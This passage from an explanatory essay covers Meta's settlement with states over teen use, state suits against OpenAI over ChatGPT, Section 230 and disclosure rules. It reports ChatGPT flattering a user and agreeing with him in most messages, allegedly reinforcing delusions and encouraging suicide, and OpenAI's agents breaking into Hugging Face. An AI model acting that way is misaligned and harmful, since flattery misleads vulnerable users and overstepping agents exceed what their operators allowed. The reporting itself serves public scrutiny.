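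The product changes, most of which must stay in place for ten years, may matter more than the money. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m. The apps will also prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers can turn off autoplay or choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems haven't personalised, and parents can make either setting compulsory.

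Some of these protections resemble ones Meta had refused or weakened. Instagram had planned to launch hidden like counts in March 2020 but later made them optional. Under the settlement, Meta will hide them from teenagers by default. Zuckerberg had also refused to disable beauty filters. Meta was already blocking teenagers from cosmetic surgery filters before the settlement, and will now block extreme make-up filters too. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the agreement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". He seems to be right about hidden likes, but the settlement came more than six years after their planned launch, and someone who was 13 then is now an adult.

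Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. It also doesn't end the suits by individuals and school districts, and its time limits don't apply to direct messages. None of the protections Meta lists changes how it ranks adults' feeds. The states sued over harm to young users, so the settlement is not a judgement on the 2018 ranking change or on the hostility that parties and publishers blamed on it. A parent can describe what happened to a daughter who couldn't stop using Instagram, but it's hard to say who could have sued because a Polish party's posts became nastier.

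None of the listed protections mentions Meta's chatbots either. The limits cover Facebook and Instagram, and Meta describes them mostly in terms of scrolling, viewing and posting. Because direct messages are exempt, a long conversation with an AI character might not count towards the two-hour limit. Meta had already suspended teenagers' access to these characters in January, so the gap will matter if the new version restores that access.

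### Why Meta wants its rivals to follow

On the day it settled, Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. It argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". If so, limits on Meta's apps alone would reduce the time teenagers spend on them without giving teenagers much more sleep.

Meta must pay the remaining $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching sum. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap in this condition and add that Meta's own limits would become stricter if it were met. Perhaps Meta thinks having its rivals follow the same rules is worth several billion dollars. It may also expect them to refuse, since they would have to pay billions to trigger the condition. In that case, Meta keeps the money and can blame them for the gap in protection.

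AI developers could make Meta's argument even more strongly, because chatbot users can switch so easily. A suit against one company may send the users who most want flattery to another. When states sued OpenAI that October, it replied that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but a common rule would also prevent companies from using the excuse that if they are careful, a rival will offer what they don't.

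### The claims against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints, and the states use the same lawyers. The eight attorneys general are a smaller group than the 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and all but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

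Three of the states' main claims against OpenAI closely follow the cases against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that a harmful product was safe. They say it designed the product to make users dependent, through flattery and imitated emotion rather than the notifications and endless feeds in the Meta cases. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent.

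The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the dependency claim most fully. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT "to keep users hooked into conversations by any means, regardless of truth", because longer conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had discovered mathematics that broke modern cryptography. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent.

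These figures are good evidence of what ChatGPT did but weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended. Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people, whereas the public record of the April 2025 update suggests a misjudged launch that managers soon reversed. Florida may not need to prove that OpenAI intended to manipulate people, because under the state's consumer protection law a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Each wilful violation can cost up to $10,000. The state says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

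Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production. Personal liability could affect launch decisions more than a fine on the company would, because a chief executive who settles disputes between safety and product staff would have his own money at stake.

The newer claims arise because a chatbot writes and acts for itself. The states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions, encouraging suicide and helping people plan violence. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa has a separate count about how the company tests such agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. That demand has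 little to do with engagement, and it could make the suits harder to settle than Meta's, since no setting comparable to a two-hour limit would satisfy it.

OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. Tests of ChatGPT for Teens have cast some doubt on how well these protections work.

### Where the cases stand

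Florida and OpenAI spent the first three months of the state's lawsuit disputing which court should hear it. A federal judge had kept Florida from trying its case against Meta at home, ruling that claims under the federal children's privacy law generally belong where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. Against OpenAI, Florida therefore disclaimed any federal claim and argued that breaking the federal privacy rules is an unfair practice under state law. OpenAI still moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. Later that month, Florida asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from third parties, according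 to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Private plaintiffs have been in court longer. According to the National Law Review, a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco in February 2026, brought by users and families who say that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" was unreasonably dangerous. More suits have followed. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing some of the plaintiffs, filed one over the death of a 15-year-old. A federal judge has also refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame, because OpenAI had argued for dismissal on the grounds that the family was already suing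 in state court.

OpenAI makes a broader defence in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept the second argument, many private claims could fail, because the law on defective design applies to products. A Florida federal court left that question open in May 2025, when it allowed a mother's claims against the companion app Character.AI to proceed. Mondaq notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits. Settlements like this compensate a family but give other companies little idea of their chances in court, so the 30 per cent in the invented example is closer to a guess than an estimate.

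Companies have still changed their products while cases were pending. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, giving up some of the engagement its business depends on. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after it was sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, and released ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida's suit. Regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The changes also mostly protect children. An adult whose chatbot has convinced him not to apologise to his brother has been harmed, but he is unlikely to realise it or find a lawyer.

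### Why Section 230 may not protect a chatbot

Facebook had a legal defence that AI developers may lack. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, but not for information they develop themselves (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2024). If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but usually not Meta. Section 230 would probably also have protected Facebook from a suit over a hostile post that the 2018 ranking had pushed to the top of a feed. Plaintiffs have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over the product's design or the company's own claims about safety, and the judge in the Meta litigation let most of the states' case proceed.

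No third party writes a chatbot's reply in the ordinary sense. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) sets out the argument that the chatbot is the speaker, so its developer can't claim to be hosting someone else's words. Character.AI did not raise that law, Section 230, as a defence in one suit over its chatbot. An expert told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence was probably not valid.

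The argument against holding chatbot companies liable is that users help produce the replies. ChatGPT writes nothing until someone types a prompt, and a determined user can get a model past its safeguards. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. Another scholar, Jess Miers, told Reason that it's hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got round them. That seems fair when a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon, but it doesn't fit Allan Brooks's case well, since he repeatedly asked whether his theory was real and was told it was.

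No court has settled whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes. Judges have become more reluctant to apply the law early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring describes rulings that a site keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts but might lose it when it uses AI to rewrite advertisements. By that logic, a chatbot that quotes a web page has a better claim to protection than one that composes advice. If courts agree, AI developers will face suits over the words their chatbots write, a more direct legal threat than Facebook faced over its ranking formula.

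### What companies have to reveal

No law made Facebook publish its ranking weights or its reasons for refusing a fix. Haugen's documents showed outsiders both, so journalists and legislators could ask precise questions. Decisions at AI companies also become public mainly through leaks, interviews and voluntary accounts, such as OpenAI's account of an update that made its chatbot flatter users and Meta's account of its AI characters. Both accounts are unusually candid, but each company decided what to include.

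Two California laws passed in 2025 require AI companies to disclose some safety information, but neither requires a company to disclose that it tested a less flattering model and rejected it because people used it less. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The other law requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

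Whistleblower protection has similar gaps. Haugen took her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and federal law protects people who report possible securities violations to it, such as a company misleading investors. California's 2025 transparency law protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A tester who thinks a new model flatters people too much may have no violation to report, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI give staff a reason to be careful.

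The state suits could narrow this gap. California already protects workers who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. If courts rule that false assurances about a chatbot's safety are illegal, an employee with test results that contradict those assurances will have a breach to report. The protection would cover telling an attorney general, but not necessarily telling a newspaper.

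### Could the fear of court discourage research?

If lawyers can use a company's internal research against it, managers have a reason not to commission any. In the invented example, suppose the company could first study whether the flattering version makes people dependent. If the study finds harm and the company launches anyway, its chance of losing in court rises from 30 to 60 per cent. With an eight-year wait, the expected legal cost doubles to $280 million at today's value, and the launch now loses $31 million. The company can avoid that loss by dropping the flattering version, as the law intends, or by skipping the study and keeping the $109 million gain. A study that found no harm would help in court, so managers are most tempted to skip it when they already suspect harm.

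Lawsuits may also discourage companies from studying or disclosing harm. The plaintiffs in the school districts' case say Meta stopped Project Mercury after it found harm, and states have alleged that Meta's lawyers pressed researchers to change findings. Candour can hurt OpenAI too, because the states' complaints quote its own admissions about Hugging Face. Company lawyers who read those complaints may well advise saying less next time.

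Florida's "should have known" standard can still make a company liable if it avoided finding out about harms. AI developers have already been warned in a letter to 13 named companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, in which state attorneys general expressed serious concern about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A company that received the letter and then ran no study would have to explain why. How well the standard works depends on judges and juries, who may find it easier to punish a company for a damning memo than for failing to investigate.

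A rule that required every developer to run the same tests would remove the choice of whether to test, and no company would be worse off in court merely for having tested. Meta's settlement imposes a similar requirement on one company. Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences, and an independent auditor will have access to its raw data and internal documents. The auditor's recommendations are generally non-binding, though Meta must correct any material weakness. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist, welcomed the independent check but noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.
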